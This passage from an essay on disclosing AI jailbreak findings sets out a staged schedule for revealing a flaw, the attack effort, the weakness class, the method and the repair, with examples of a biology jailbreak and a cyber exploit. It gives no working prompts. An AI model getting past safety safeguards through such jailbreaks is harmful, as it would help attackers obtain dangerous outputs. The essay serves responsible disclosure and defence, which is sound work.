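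| Part of the finding | Launch day | After both repairs | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Yes, including that the repair is incomplete | Yes, with dates | Yes, with any recurrences |
| The effort it took | No | Yes, with the access the tester had | Yes |
| The class of weakness | No | Yes, in a sentence or two | Yes, in more detail |
| The general method | No | No | Yes, if a new check shows that it is hard to rebuild |
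| The working prompts | Developers only | Developers and auditors | Developers, auditors and vetted researchers |
| The harmful outputs | Developer and expert graders only | The same | The same |
| The repair | Only that work continues | In outline, with the retest results | In more detail |

The launch-day statement belongs in the system card, in the tester's own words. OpenAI set a precedent when it disclosed in its GPT-5 system card that it was still patching one of UK AISI's jailbreaks. The statement might encourage some attackers, but they already have good reason to think that every model has a jailbreak. If the card omitted it, customers and officials would reasonably assume that the safeguards had held.

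The tester should publish the nine-hour figure only after the developer has repaired the safeguards. While the attack still works, a skilled attacker could infer from the figure that a couple of days' effort might be enough. After the repair, it is a useful baseline, especially if the tester also reports how long the repaired version withstood a new attack. The developer should report how many more harmless biology questions the new safeguards block.

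A deadline would keep a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely. For example, if either company had not fixed the flaw within 90 days of the tester's report, the tester could publish how much effort the attack took and the fact that the flaw remained, but still not the class of weakness or the method. That would pressure the company without helping attackers much.

A year later, the tester should ask engineers to rebuild the attack from the draft paper with the best AI agents available. If they succeed quickly, or if the technique still works on a capable open-weight model, the method should go only to vetted researchers. The harmful answers should stay secret either way, because fixing the model does not make laboratory instructions less dangerous.

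A tester could publish more about a cyber jailbreak at that stage. If the model had produced an exploit for a software flaw, and most users had installed the patch by then, the tester could publish even the exploit, which would help defenders check for unpatched systems.
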